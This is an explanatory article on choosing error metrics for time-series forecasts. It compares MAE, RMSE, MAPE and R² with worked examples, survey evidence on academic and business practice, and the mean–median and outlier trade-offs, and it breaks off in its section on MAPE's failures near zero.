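# Choosing error metrics for time-series forecasts: MAE and RMSE against MAPE and R²

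## The four metrics and who uses them

A time series is a sequence of measurements in order of time, such as a shop's weekly sales, a city's hourly electricity demand or a country's yearly output. Forecasting extends the sequence into the future. To judge a forecasting method, people wait for the real values, compare them with the forecasts and summarize the differences in one number, called an error metric or accuracy measure. Supply-chain departments often use it as a key performance indicator (KPI). Companies use it to choose between forecasting models and to hold their planners to a target, and researchers use it to rank methods.

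Of the many metrics for forecast error, four are especially common. They are the mean absolute error (MAE), the root mean squared error (RMSE), the mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) and R², the coefficient of determination. Forecasting specialists usually recommend MAE or RMSE, and often add that people in practice prefer these two as well. The soundness of the recommendation depends on some mathematics and on what a forecast is for, while the claim about practice can be checked by counting which metrics people use. The available counts are patchy, but they show that academic journals and businesses differ in the metrics they use.

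### Forecasts, errors and test data

MAE, RMSE, MAPE and R² are all metrics for point forecasts. A point forecast is a single number for a future value, such as "we will sell 100 units next week". Forecasters can also give a range or a predictive distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible value. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, argues that forecasts should be distributions, but accepts that decision-making, market mechanisms, reporting requirements and tradition keep point forecasts in demand.

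The forecast error is the actual value minus the forecast. If a shop sells 120 units after a forecast of 108, the error is +12, so a positive error means the forecast was too low. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers commonly subtract in this order. *Error measures*, a chapter of an online textbook on demand forecasting, instead uses the forecast minus the demand, because a forecast above demand then has a positive error, which fits everyday intuition. The order doesn't affect the four metrics, since each discards the sign.

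An accuracy metric has to discard the sign of each error so that positive and negative errors don't cancel. *Error measures* gives an example in which sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. A flat forecast of 11 is off by one unit every month, but its errors average zero. A second forecast follows the zigzag but is half a unit too low every month, so its errors average half a unit. Forecasters call the flat forecast unbiased and the second more accurate, because bias concerns the direction of the errors and accuracy their size.

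A model can reproduce numbers it has already seen without having learnt anything useful about the future, so evaluators score it on test data, which are later observations that they keep back from it. *Improving Forecast Quality in Practice* (Fildes and Petropoulos) advises companies to do this with their own records, by withholding the most recent data and forecasting from a snapshot of the earlier history. Researchers do the same when they build benchmarks, the standard tests used to compare many models. *QUITOBENCH* (Xue, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses traffic records from the payment platform Alipay and sets one cutoff for every series, 28 July 2023. Models may learn from anything before that date and are scored on what came after. *LiveHouse-TS* (Wen, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter benchmark, in which models must issue their forecasts before the real values exist.

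How far ahead a forecast reaches is its horizon. Fildes and Petropoulos mention half-hourly forecasts for call centres, forecasts within the day for retailers, and horizons of months for some manufacturers. Errors normally grow with the horizon, and the way an evaluator averages over it can change the picture a good deal. Buczyński, Woźniak and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning vs. Statistical Models for Multi-Horizon Price Forecasting of Second-Hand Electronics*, tracked asking prices of used phones and laptops on Polish marketplaces. Among their models was the naive forecast, which simply repeats the last observed value. One day ahead it missed by 0.72% on average, and on the seventh day by 2.37%. Averaged over all seven days, the miss comes to 1.55%, which is correct but flattering if the business needs the price a week from now. Fildes and Petropoulos list this kind of averaging among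 the key mistakes companies make in measuring accuracy. (The percentages are small partly because Buczyński and colleagues smoothed the prices with a 30-day moving average, so tomorrow's figure looks a lot like today's.)

### The formulas

In the formulas, yₜ is the actual value in period t, ŷₜ is the forecast of it, and n is the number of periods in the test data. Σ means "add up over all n periods".

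MAE = (1/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ|

The mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the forecast errors, ignoring their signs. It has the same units as the data, so an MAE of 3.6 on a shop's sales means the forecasts missed by 3.6 units on average. Some books and much business software call it the mean absolute deviation, or MAD.

RMSE = √[ (1/n) Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² ]

RMSE is the square root of the mean squared error (MSE), which is the average of the squared errors. If sales are in dollars, MSE is in squared dollars, which are hard to interpret, and taking the root converts the figure back to dollars. RMSE resembles a standard deviation of the errors. Unlike MAE, it is not the average size of the errors, because squaring gives an error of 10 a hundred times the weight of an error of 1.

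MAPE = (100%/n) Σ |yₜ − ŷₜ| / yₜ

MAPE is the average of the absolute errors, each expressed as a percentage of the actual value for the same period. The formula assumes that all actual values are above zero, and it is undefined if any of them is zero. Some forecasters divide by the forecast instead, a variant that Gneiting lists separately as relative error. Two firms that both quote a "percentage error" may therefore have calculated it differently.

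R² = 1 − Σ (yₜ − ŷₜ)² / Σ (yₜ − ȳ)²

Here ȳ is the mean of the actual values in the test data. The numerator is the sum of the model's squared errors, and the denominator is the sum of the squared errors from forecasting ȳ in every period. A perfect model scores 1, a model as accurate as the constant mean forecast scores 0, and a worse one scores below 0. R² is the only one of the four metrics for which higher is better. Several other quantities are also called R², and they can give different values for the same forecasts.

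MAE and RMSE are scale-dependent, meaning they vary with the units and size of the series, so an MAE of 15 could be excellent for one product and poor for another. MAPE and R² have no units. On a single test set, though, R² and RMSE always rank models the same way, because the denominator of R² is the same for every model.

### One set of forecasts, three winners

Suppose a shop sells 100, 120, 80, 2 and 98 units of a product in five successive periods, and three models forecast those sales.

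| Period | Actual sales | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 98 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 120 | 122 | 108 | 120 |
| 3 | 80 | 78 | 72 | 80 |
| 4 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 98 | 100 | 88 | 84 |

Model A is close in every ordinary period and overshoots by 10 in the bad one. Model B predicts the bad period exactly but is about 10% too low in all the others. Model C is exact in three periods, within one unit in the bad period, and off by 14 in the last.

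Model A's absolute errors are 2, 2, 2, 10 and 2, which average to an MAE of 3.6. Their squares are 4, 4, 4, 100 and 4, which average 23.2, and the square root of that is the RMSE, 4.82. As percentages of actual sales, the errors are 2%, 1.7%, 2.5%, 500% and 2%, which average to a MAPE of 101.6%. For R², mean sales are 80, and the squared differences between actual sales and that mean add up to 8,408. The squared errors add up to 116, so R² is 1 − 116/8,408, or 0.986. The same steps give the table's figures for the other two models.

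| Metric | Model A | Model B | Model C | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 3.6 | 8.0 | 3.0 | C |
| RMSE | 4.82 | 9.03 | 6.28 | A |
| MAPE | 101.6% | 8.0% | 12.9% | B |
| R² | 0.986 | 0.951 | 0.977 | A |

Each of the three models is the best by at least one metric. Model A's MAPE is more than twelve times model B's, but its MAE is less than half of B's. The metrics disagree because they give different weight to the errors in the fourth period, when sales are tiny, and the fifth, when model C makes its single large error. All three models have an R² above 0.95, including one that forecasts a tenth too low in four of the five periods, so someone who looked only at R² would hardly notice a problem with any of them.

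The five numbers are an artificial example chosen to make the conflict clear, but practitioners are familiar with the problem. Manning's *Choosing the best forecasting KPI*, a chapter of a handbook for demand planners, warns, based on its own case study, that the KPI a planner picks can change which forecast they choose.

### What academics count with

The best evidence on which metrics academics use is Gneiting's hand count of papers in the 2008 volumes of twelve journals in forecasting, statistics, econometrics and meteorology. He counted an article as a forecasting paper if it had a table or figure that summarized predictive performance as an average score, then recorded whether it used squared, absolute or percentage errors. MSE and RMSE count together as squared error, and a paper that used several metrics counts under each.

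In the *International Journal of Forecasting* he found 32 forecasting papers, of which 21 used squared error, 10 absolute error and 8 percentage error. Across all twelve journals, his rows add up to 208 forecasting papers, of which 177 used squared error, 51 absolute error and 17 percentage error. Squared error was most common in econometrics, where 13 of the 14 papers used it, and in meteorology, where 98 of the 109 did. Only 3 papers from the two fields together used percentage error. Of the 17 papers that used percentage error, 13 appeared in the two forecasting journals. The count has no column for R², but R² is a rescaling of squared error, so a paper that reported it would most likely have been counted under squared error.

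The claim that people prefer MAE and RMSE holds for the journals of 2008. More precisely, researchers preferred squared error, and absolute error was a distant second.

### What businesses count with

Gneiting also tabulates four surveys of businesses and other organisations, giving the share of respondents who used each kind of error. The surveys are by Carbone and Armstrong (1982), Mentzer and Kahn (1995), McCarthy and colleagues (2006), and Fildes and Goodwin (2007).

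| Survey | Squared error | Absolute error | Percentage error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbone and Armstrong, 1982 | 27% | 19% | 9% |
| Mentzer and Kahn, 1995 | 10% | 25% | 52% |
| McCarthy and colleagues, 2006 | 6% | 20% | 45% |
| Fildes and Goodwin, 2007 | 9% | 36% | 44% |

Percentage error ranks last in the 1982 survey and first in every later one. Squared error, the most popular measure in journals, falls from 27% to between 6% and 10%. Absolute error never drops below 19% and reaches 36% in the latest survey, not very far behind percentage error. The claim that businesses prefer MAE and RMSE is therefore wrong by a wide margin for RMSE and by a smaller one for MAE.

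The table probably exaggerates the jump between 1982 and 1995, because Carbone and Armstrong polled academics as well as practitioners, and academics like squared errors. The most reliable part of the table is the three later surveys' much more consistent result for percentage error, which ranges from 44% to 52% over twelve years. The table does not separate the metric a firm shows its managers from the one it uses to pick models, and a firm could well use MAPE for one and something else for the other.

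Gneiting and Tichy offer compatible explanations for the popularity of percentage errors. Gneiting presumes that they are popular because business forecasts concern demand, sales or costs, which are never negative, so a percentage of the actual value usually makes sense. Tichy (2023), in *Time to Retire the MAPE*, attributes their popularity to the managers and executives who act on forecasts, because they understand a percentage at once. He says researchers and even most practitioners have known the flaws of MAPE for years.

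After 2007 there is less evidence, and more of it comes from commercial sources. Demand Planning LLC, a consultancy, polled supply-chain and demand-planning professionals in 2012 and reported that 52% of them used WMAPE, which divides the sum of the absolute errors by the sum of actual demand. *More on forecasting benchmarks* (Gilliland, 2012) gives the combined share for MAPE and WMAPE in the same poll as 67%. If each respondent named one metric, only about 15% used plain MAPE. The distinction matters for the claim under test because WMAPE on a single series is MAE divided by average demand, so it ranks models exactly as MAE does. Most of the poll's respondents would then have been using a scaled form of MAE.

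Gilliland, then a product marketing manager at the software company SAS, was not much impressed by the poll's other findings. It reported average forecast errors of 39% for consumer goods and 36% for chemicals without making clear how they were calculated, and he suspected that the respondents had not all used the same formula. He also generally distrusts unaudited survey answers. Fildes and Petropoulos similarly call the samples in industry surveys of accuracy too small and unscientific for valid inference. These doubts apply more to the reported error levels than to which metric a firm uses, but a consultancy's newsletter poll is weak evidence for either.

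A 2018 survey by Gartner, a research and advisory firm, found that MAPE was the most popular metric in sales and operations planning, according to Tichy's *Mean Absolute Percentage Error has served its duty and should now retire*. The article, on the website of supply-chain software vendor Blue Yonder, argues against MAPE and cites the Gartner finding as a complaint, without giving a percentage.

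There appears to be no published survey from the 2020s that breaks practice down by metric. The closest scholarly one is *Business forecasting methods*, in which Goodwin, Hoover and colleagues (2023) surveyed 370 managers in October 2020 and June 2021 about their use of systematic forecasting, meaning statistical or machine-learning methods with room for human judgment. Among organisations that use such methods always or sometimes, more than 90% said that they evaluate and monitor forecast accuracy. The reported results also cover software, judgmental adjustments and the reporting of uncertainty, but not the choice of metric. The survey also found that 44% of the firms rarely or never use systematic methods, and many of those may have no preferred accuracy metric.

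The other evidence from this decade agrees with the older surveys. ISM's *The Monthly Metric* (2024), a column from the Institute for Supply Management, puts "demand forecast error percentage" at the top of Gartner's pyramid of supply-chain metrics. Qu (2026), in *Beyond Forecast Accuracy*, an article in a journal for business forecasters, argues that the same MAPE can have very different implications for different businesses and that firms should also measure bias and stability. Even in this critique, Qu expects readers to be using MAPE. It seems safe to conclude that percentage errors of some kind still lead in business reporting. Nobody seems to have measured recently how large the lead is, or how much of it belongs to MAPE proper and how much to the weighted version.

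### Current research practice

Since 2008, researchers have moved from squared error towards absolute error, which they now commonly rescale before comparing series. They have not moved towards MAPE or R². Wen and colleagues list the metrics used in twelve benchmarks for time-series models from 2021 to 2026, including their own. Six of the twelve use MASE, which is MAE divided by the error of a naive forecast on the historical data. Six use CRPS, which scores whole predictive distributions. Five report MAE, MSE or RMSE in a more or less plain form, three report plain MAPE, and none reports R².

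QuitoBench, by Xue and colleagues, compares ten models' forecasts of 1,290 series, with MAE as the primary metric. It ranks the models from 1 to 10 by MAE on each series, then averages the ranks so that the comparison is fair across series of very different scales. Averaging the raw MAEs would let a busy application with millions of requests outweigh a quiet one. The paper also reports MSE and finds that the metrics largely agree.

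In LiveHouse-TS, Wen and colleagues use RMSE, but first normalise each series by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation, so that magnitudes are comparable across datasets. They add MAPE only where the target values stay away from zero. This restriction matters because their collection includes temperatures and earthquake counts, which can both be zero.

By contrast, the study of second-hand electronics by Buczyński and colleagues uses MAPE as its main criterion. They wrote it for a subscription business that has to predict what a phone or laptop will be worth months ahead. Staff without technical training act on the price recommendations, so the metric must make sense to them. It must also allow comparison between a phone at 300 Polish złoty (PLN) and a MacBook at 6,000, which a percentage does. The company's own risk limit is also a percentage, as it regards its pricing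 as safe when errors stay below 5%.

MAPE alone does not meet two other requirements on their list. One mismatched listing should not dominate the result, and the evaluation should show whether predicted prices were too high or too low, because an overestimate costs the company money when a device loses value faster than expected. To limit the effect of outliers, they add a second version of MAPE that caps the most extreme tenth of the percentage errors at each end before averaging. They call it W-MAPE, for "Winsorized", which is easy to confuse with WMAPE, the weighted version that demand planners use. They keep RMSE because a large error on an expensive item has direct financial consequences.

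Buczyński and colleagues acknowledge that MAPE becomes unstable near zero, but explain that their data contain no near-zero prices. During preparation they removed every listing below 300 PLN, a threshold that matches the company's operational price range. Their use of MAPE therefore depends on the same condition that Wen and colleagues set in LiveHouse-TS.

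## What MAE and RMSE reward

In the shop example, model C had the lowest MAE and model A the lowest RMSE, although both metrics use the same errors in the same units. The rankings differ because RMSE squares the errors, which gives large errors more weight. Squaring also changes which number a forecaster should report when the future is uncertain.

### The mean and the median

Suppose a forecaster has a predictive distribution for next week's sales, Y, and must report a single number, x. The optimal point forecast is the x with the lowest expected error, so it depends on the error metric.

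Under squared error the quantity to minimise is E[(Y − x)²], where E means the expected value. If μ is the mean of Y, it splits into two parts:

E[(Y − x)²] = Var(Y) + (μ − x)²

The expected squared error of a forecast x is Var(Y) + (x − μ)², where μ is the mean of Y. Only the second term depends on x, and it is zero when x = μ, so forecasting the mean minimizes expected squared error. The mean also minimizes RMSE, because taking a square root doesn't change which forecast has the lowest score.

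For absolute error, let F(x) be the probability that sales turn out at or below x, and imagine raising the forecast by a tiny amount. If sales end up below x, which has probability F(x), the error grows by that amount. If they end up above x, which has probability 1 − F(x), the error shrinks by the same amount. The rate of change of the expected absolute error is therefore

F(x) − (1 − F(x)) = 2F(x) − 1

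This is zero when F(x) = ½, so the best forecast is the median, the value that sales are equally likely to exceed or fall short of. The calculation depends only on whether each outcome is above or below the forecast, so raising the highest possible outcome from 200 units to 2,000 raises the mean but doesn't change the median.

The same thing happens with the shop's five sales figures (100, 120, 80, 2 and 98), which have a mean of 80 and a median of 98. A constant forecast of 80 has the lower RMSE (41.0 against 44.8), and a constant forecast of 98 has the lower MAE (27.6 against 31.2). The single bad period lowers the mean a lot but hardly affects the median.

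If a distribution is symmetric, its mean and median are equal, so MAE and RMSE have the same best forecast. Many business quantities, such as sales, prices and waiting times, can't go below zero but occasionally run very high, so their mean usually lies above their median.

### Consistency

People who ask for a forecast rarely specify whether they want the mean or the median. Gneiting quotes Engelberg, Manski and Williams (2009), who noted that forecasters asked only for their "best prediction" may report means, medians or some other feature of their beliefs. Their scores then partly depend on whether they happened to guess which metric would be used.

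Gneiting's remedy is to require that the metric be consistent with the quantity the forecaster was asked for. In words, a forecaster who honestly reports that quantity must not be able to expect a better score by reporting any other number. As an inequality, with S(x, y) for the score of forecast x when the actual value is y, and t for the requested quantity:

E[S(t, Y)] ≤ E[S(x, Y)] for every alternative forecast x

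The expectation is over the forecaster's own predictive distribution, and the inequality must hold for every distribution the forecaster might have. Squared error satisfies it when t is the mean, and absolute error when t is the median. According to Gneiting, organisations can comply either by announcing the metric before anyone forecasts or by naming the quantity they want and scoring it with a metric that is consistent for it.

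Consistency narrows the choice of metric but doesn't settle it, because squared error is only one of a family of scores that are consistent for the mean. Taggart (2021), in *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss*, notes that the choice within such a family can change how forecasters rank. This can happen when the forecasts are imperfect, as real ones are.

An experiment from the Australian Bureau of Meteorology shows what goes wrong without consistency. *Evaluating time-to-event forecasts under fixed-horizon right-censoring* (Taggart, Loveday and Louis, 2026) simulates the time until failure of 10,000 products. Two of the simulated forecasters, Hannah and Penny, know everything about each product except a final random stretch of time, which averages one month. Hannah knows the true distribution of that stretch, but Penny wrongly believes it averages half a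 month, so she forecasts failures too early. Hannah is the better forecaster by construction.

| What they report and how it is scored | Hannah | Penny |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, by squared error | 0.987 | 1.229 |
| Mean, by absolute error | 0.729 | 0.706 |
| Median, by absolute error | 0.686 | 0.754 |

Hannah wins in both rows where the metric fits the number reported. In the middle row the metric doesn't fit, and Penny wins because of her mistake. The final stretch has an exponential distribution with a mean of 1 month and a median of about 0.69. The best forecast under that row's metric is the median, so Hannah's mean forecast, which adds 1 month, is 0.31 too high, while Penny's, which adds 0.5, is only 0.19 too low.

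### Forecasting below the average

The lognormal distribution is a common model for skewed quantities. A variable is lognormal if its logarithm is normally distributed with mean μ and standard deviation σ. Its median is e^μ and its mean is e^(μ + σ²/2), so with μ = 0 and σ = 1 the median is 1 and the mean is about 1.65. The table gives the expected scores of two forecasters who both know this distribution exactly.

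| Forecast | Expected absolute error | Root of expected squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Median, 1.00 | 1.13 | 2.26 |
| Mean, 1.65 | 1.26 | 2.16 |

Forecasting the median gives an MAE 11% lower than forecasting the mean, but the forecast is 39% below the average outcome. Forecasting the mean gives a number that is too high 69% of the time. That looks bad if you only count misses, but these overestimates are small, while the less frequent underestimates are large.

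Whether forecasting below the average does harm depends on how the forecasts are used. Suppose a company sells 100 products with independent demand, each following this distribution in thousands of units. Expected total demand is 165,000 units, but the median forecasts add up to 100,000. The standard deviation of the total is only about 22,000, so actual demand would almost never be that low. If the company chose its model by MAE and budgeted from the sum of the forecasts, it would plan for roughly 60% of expected demand, even though no individual forecast would look wrong.

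This happens because the medians of separate series, unlike their means, generally don't add up to the median of the total. *Do we want coherent hierarchical forecasts, or minimal MAPEs or MAEs?* (2022), a commentary on retail and supply-chain forecasting, works through a milder case, with two series that each have a mean of 2 and a median of 1.678. The means add up to 4, which is the mean of the total whatever the correlation. The medians add up to 3.356, but the median of the total is 3.672 if the series are uncorrelated, 3.420 if they have a strong positive correlation and 3.828 if they have a strong negative one. So the forecasts with the lowest MAE for each series don't add up to the forecast with the lowest MAE for the total.

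The commentary concludes that when forecasts must add up, for example from stores to regions, only squared-error metrics make sense unless the distributions are symmetric. It warns that daily sales of a single product in a single shop are not symmetrically distributed. It also questions whether every set of forecasts needs to add up. A stock level that covers demand on 95% of days is useful for each shop, but there is no reason to expect the shops' levels to sum to the right level for a central warehouse.

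Analysts can also forecast the median without meaning to. They often take logarithms of sales before fitting a model, then convert the forecasts back. If the errors are symmetric on the log scale, the converted forecast is the median of sales, as R-bloggers' *The forecast mean after back-transformation* (2014) explains for a popular forecasting package in R. *Identifying and Overcoming Transformation Bias in Forecasting Models* (2022) found this effect in models of product sales. Their errors averaged close to zero in logarithms, but the models under-forecast once converted back to units. For lognormal data, multiplying the converted forecast by e^(σ²/2), where σ² is the variance of the errors on the log scale, gives the mean. This correction raises MAE, so it will look like a mistake to an evaluator who uses only that metric.

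### Training on one metric and scoring on another

Most forecasting models learn by minimising a loss function, a formula for the error on past data. Training on squared error (L2 loss) pushes forecasts towards the mean, and training on absolute error (L1 loss) pushes them towards the median, so a model has an advantage on the metric that matches its loss. In *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) criticise papers that compare methods by MAE after training their own method on L1 loss and every competitor on L2. Part of the reported improvement then comes from the loss function, which the competitors could have used too.

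*Leveraging Continuous Trade Data for Intraday Imbalance Price Forecasting* (2026) compares electricity price forecasts from one model fitted by least squares and others fitted in a way equivalent to minimising MAE. On RMSE, the least-squares model comes close to the others and beats some of them in one setup, which the study attributes to the fitting method.

A model that outputs a predictive distribution can avoid the problem by using a different point forecast for each metric. *From Jumps to Signatures* (2026), which forecasts the gaps between events, uses the median of its simulated outcomes for MAE and their mean for MSE. But *LLM Pretraining Shapes a Generalizable Manifold* (2026) scores the predicted median on MSE and RMSE as well as MAE, and the electricity study also uses the median for all of its probabilistic models. On skewed data, scoring the median understates how well such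 models could do on RMSE.

Forecasters disagree somewhat about how closely training and scoring have to match. Rostami-Tabar (2026), in *What Is the Best Point Forecast?*, advises first working out whether the decision needs a mean, a median or something else, then using one matching measure for both training and evaluation. Modern Forecasting's *Are you sure you're precise?*, a blog post on R, agrees that the problem should determine the metric but says a model trained on MSE need not be scored on MSE. If the business needs a median, MAE is the right test of every candidate model, however it was trained. I think the two positions are compatible once the purpose of the forecast is fixed, because matching is good advice for someone building a model, while an evaluator shouldn't choose a metric to suit how a model was built.

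### How squaring weights large errors

The variance of any set of numbers is the average of their squares minus the square of their average. Applied to the absolute errors, this gives an exact link between the two metrics:

RMSE² = MAE² + variance of the absolute errors

Model A in the shop example has an MAE of 3.6, and its absolute errors have a variance of 10.24, so its MSE is 3.6² + 10.24 = 23.2. Model C has an MAE of 3 and a variance of 30.4, so its MSE is 3² + 30.4 = 39.4. Model C has the smaller average error, but its errors are so uneven that its RMSE is higher. Its one miss of 14 units makes up 93% of its total absolute error and 99.5% of its total squared error.

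*Mean absolute error and root mean square error* (2017), a conference abstract on ocean forecasts, suggests plotting each model's MAE against the standard deviation of its absolute errors. By the Pythagorean theorem, a model's distance from the origin is then its RMSE, so the chart shows whether a high RMSE comes from errors that are usually large or from occasional very large ones.

The identity also shows that RMSE can never be smaller than MAE. The two are equal when every error has the same size. At the other extreme, when one period contains all the error, RMSE equals √n times MAE, where n is the number of periods:

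MAE ≤ RMSE ≤ √n × MAE

With five periods, RMSE can be at most 2.24 times MAE. The ratio of RMSE to MAE is 1.13 for model B, 1.34 for model A and 2.09 for model C, which is close to the maximum. If errors are normally distributed around zero, the ratio is √(π/2), or about 1.25. On a long test set, a ratio well above that suggests a few unusually large errors, or a mixture of calm and volatile periods.

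On real data, the best model by MAE is often not the best by RMSE. In QuitoBench, Xue and colleagues found that the same model had the lowest MAE and the lowest MSE in only 54.4% of 232,200 test instances.

### The dispute over which is better

Environmental scientists have argued about the two metrics. Willmott and Matsuura (2005), in *Advantages of the mean absolute error (MAE)*, call RMSE an inappropriate and misinterpreted measure of average error. They object that it mixes the average size of the errors with the variability of those sizes and the square root of the number of errors. For example, four errors of 2 give an MAE and an RMSE of 2, while three perfect forecasts and one error of 8 give the same MAE but an RMSE of 4.

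In *Climate and other models may be more accurate than reported*, Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura (2017) estimated monthly rainfall at South American weather stations from the surrounding stations and plotted the RMSE at each station against the MAE. RMSE exceeded MAE by erratic amounts, with larger gaps at some wet locations near the equator. The three argue that policymakers who read RMSEs in climate reports will think the models less accurate than they are, and they want scientists to stop reporting RMSE as a measure of average error.

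Chai and Draxler (2014), in *Root mean square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)?*, reply that the 2005 paper showed only that RMSE is not MAE, since one could equally hold RMSE fixed and watch MAE vary. This seems right, because RMSE overstates the average error only for a reader who takes it to be the average error. Many readers do, though, so MAE is the safer number to report to them.

The complaint that RMSE grows with the number of errors is weaker. The maximum possible RMSE rises with √n, but the actual RMSE need not. Chai and Draxler drew random errors from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. With four errors, the RMSE ranged from 0.65 to 1.48 across five samples. With 100 it was between 1.00 and 1.05, and with a million it was 1.00 every time, while MAE settled at 0.80. Willmott and his co-authors have a stronger case when extreme errors are common, because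 a larger sample is more likely to include one.

Chai and Draxler defend RMSE mainly because it suits normally distributed errors. They also note that squares are easier to work with than absolute values when calculating how the error changes with the model's parameters, and that RMSE tends to separate good models from bad ones more clearly because it gives extra weight to the worst conditions. They recommend using several metrics together.

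Hodson (2022), in *Root-mean-square error (RMSE) or mean absolute error (MAE)*, calls the dispute a false dichotomy and resolves it using likelihood, the probability that a model would have produced the observed data. If errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the probability of an error e is proportional to exp(−e²/2σ²). Multiplying these probabilities over all periods adds the squared errors in the exponent, so the most likely model is the one with the smallest RMSE. If errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and fatter tails, the probability is proportional to exp(−|e|/b), where b sets the spread, and the most likely model is the one with the smallest MAE.

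Hodson therefore advises choosing the metric to fit the errors one expects. He is wary of the common practice of reporting both, because if the evidence clearly favours one error distribution, the other metric only confuses the reader. Gneiting's advice still applies. Normal and Laplace distributions are symmetric, so their mean and median are equal, and the only question is which metric identifies the better model more reliably. With skewed data, MAE targets the median and RMSE the mean, so a forecaster who needs a total should not switch to MAE just because the errors have fat tails.

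Part of the hostility to RMSE within forecasting comes from research on comparing accuracy across series. Willmott, Robeson and Matsuura cite J. Scott Armstrong, who told practitioners in 2001 not to use RMSE. In *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods*, Armstrong and Fred Collopy had earlier tested error measures on 90 annual and 101 quarterly economic series and judged RMSE unreliable for such comparisons. That is a strong reason not to pool RMSEs from series of different scales, but a much weaker reason to avoid RMSE on a single series.

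### Outliers and Huber loss

An outlier is a value far from the rest, such as a typing error in a sales record or a week of panic buying. If model A's error of 10 had been 100, its MAE would have risen sixfold, from 3.6 to 21.6, and its RMSE ninefold, from 4.8 to 44.8. MAE is less sensitive to outliers than RMSE, but one bad record can still distort it because it is an average. Hodson describes a more robust alternative, the median absolute deviation. Its abbreviation, MAD, is also used in business for MAE.

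Fisher showed in 1920 that squared error is the best choice for exactly normal errors. According to Hodson, Fisher let the astronomer Arthur Eddington add a footnote saying that absolute error often did better in practice, because real observations include some outliers. Chai and Draxler suggest that discarding outliers several orders of magnitude larger than the other errors may be justifiable before calculating RMSE. In forecasting, this is risky unless the recorded value is known to be wrong, since a week of panic buying may be the one that cost the company most.

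Huber loss, which the statistician Peter Huber introduced in 1964, treats small errors like squared error and large ones like absolute error. For an error e and a threshold a that the user chooses, it is

½e² if |e| ≤ a, and a|e| − ½a² if |e| > a

Taggart explains why the Australian Bureau of Meteorology adopted it for temperature forecasts. The bureau's staff believed that the public hardly minds an error of 1°C, dislikes one of 4°C, and sees little difference between 8°C and 9°C. They therefore wanted a metric that rated five errors of 1°C as better than one error of 4°C and four perfect forecasts. It also had to rate one error of 9°C and one perfect forecast as better than errors of 8°C and 4°C.

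| Metric | Five errors of 1°C | Four perfect forecasts, one error of 4°C | One error of 9°C, one perfect forecast | Errors of 8°C and 4°C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 1 | 0.8 | 4.5 | 6 |
| MSE | 1 | 3.2 | 40.5 | 40 |
| Mean Huber loss, a = 3 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 11.25 | 13.5 |

MAE gets the first pair the wrong way round and MSE the second. Huber loss with a threshold of 3°C gets both right.

The drawback of Huber loss is its unfamiliar target. The optimal point forecast is what Taggart calls the Huber mean, which lies between the median and the mean. Deviations above and below it balance once every deviation larger than the threshold *a* is reduced to *a*. A very small threshold gives the median and a very large one the mean. For the lognormal distribution with μ = 0 and σ = 1, a threshold of 1 gives a Huber mean of about 1.15, against a median of 1 and a mean of 1.65. Few managers would know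 how to use that number, and Huber means, like medians, don't generally add up to the right total. The threshold also has to be set separately for each kind of data, and the bureau uses different ones for temperature and wind.

### What the two metrics share

Neither MAE nor RMSE divides by the actual value, so both work on any numerical series, including one with zeros or negative values, such as temperatures or net cash flow. Both are in the units of the data, so a planner can compare them directly with a stock level or a price. MAE is popular because it is easy to understand and compute, according to *Evaluating forecast accuracy*, a section of a textbook by Hyndman and Athanasopoulos.

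MAE and RMSE correspond to losses that modellers already use for training. *Variational Augmented Invertible Koopman Autoencoder for probabilistic time series forecasting* (2026) describes MSE as a common choice for both training and evaluating neural networks. A company can therefore use standard software to train a model directly on the metric it will use to evaluate that model.

MAE is defined for every series, but it isn't always useful. When sales are zero in more than half of the periods, the median is zero, so always forecasting zero can give the lowest MAE.

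The main limitation MAE and RMSE share is scale-dependence, which is a problem even when all the series are in the same units. If one product sells a hundred times as much as another and the forecasts for both are off by 10%, the larger product adds a hundred times as much to the pooled MAE and ten thousand times as much to the pooled MSE. To deal with this, forecasters usually rescale the errors, while companies have more often used percentage errors.

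## Why MAPE fails near zero and favours low forecasts

MAPE removes units by dividing each error by the actual value for the same period, and this division causes all its problems. The percentage error becomes very large when the actual value is small and is undefined when it is zero. A forecaster who is unsure of the outcome can also improve their expected MAPE by forecasting too low.

### Small actual values

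In the fourth period of the shop example, model A forecast 12 units and the shop sold 2. The table keeps that forecast and lets the actual figure shrink. (Sales of 0.1 make sense for something the shop sells by weight.)

| Actual sales in period 4 | Absolute error | Percentage error | Model A's MAE | Model A's MAPE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 | 500% | 3.60 | 101.6% |
| 1 | 11 | 1,100% | 3.80 | 221.6% |
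| 0.1 | 11.9 | 11,900% | 3.98 | 2,381.6% |
| 0 | 12 | undefined | 4.00 | undefined |

From the first row to the last, the absolute error grows by a fifth, while the percentage error rises from 500% to 11,900% and is then undefined in the last row, where the actual value is zero.

Even the first row describes model A badly, because the fourth period supplies 98% of the total percentage error and the errors in the other four periods are all 2.5% or less. A model that always forecasts zero is off by exactly 100% whenever sales are positive, so its MAPE is 100%. That is slightly better than model A's, even though model A is usually within two units.

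Values at or near zero are common in real data. Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, compared metrics when most textbooks recommended MAPE. Their test series included the monthly stock returns of Walt Disney and the monthly sales of a lubricant sold in large containers. Both series contain exact zeros, and many of the results were infinite. They stress that these series are not unusual.

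Electricity prices cause the same problem because they can fall close to zero when wind and solar output is high and demand is low. According to the review *Forecasting day-ahead electricity prices* (2020), MAPE in this field mostly reflects low-price hours, regardless of the size of the errors in euros, and so is not very informative. *Forecasting Day-Ahead Electricity Prices in the Integrated Single Electricity Market* (2024), a study of the Irish market, omits MAPE partly for this reason.

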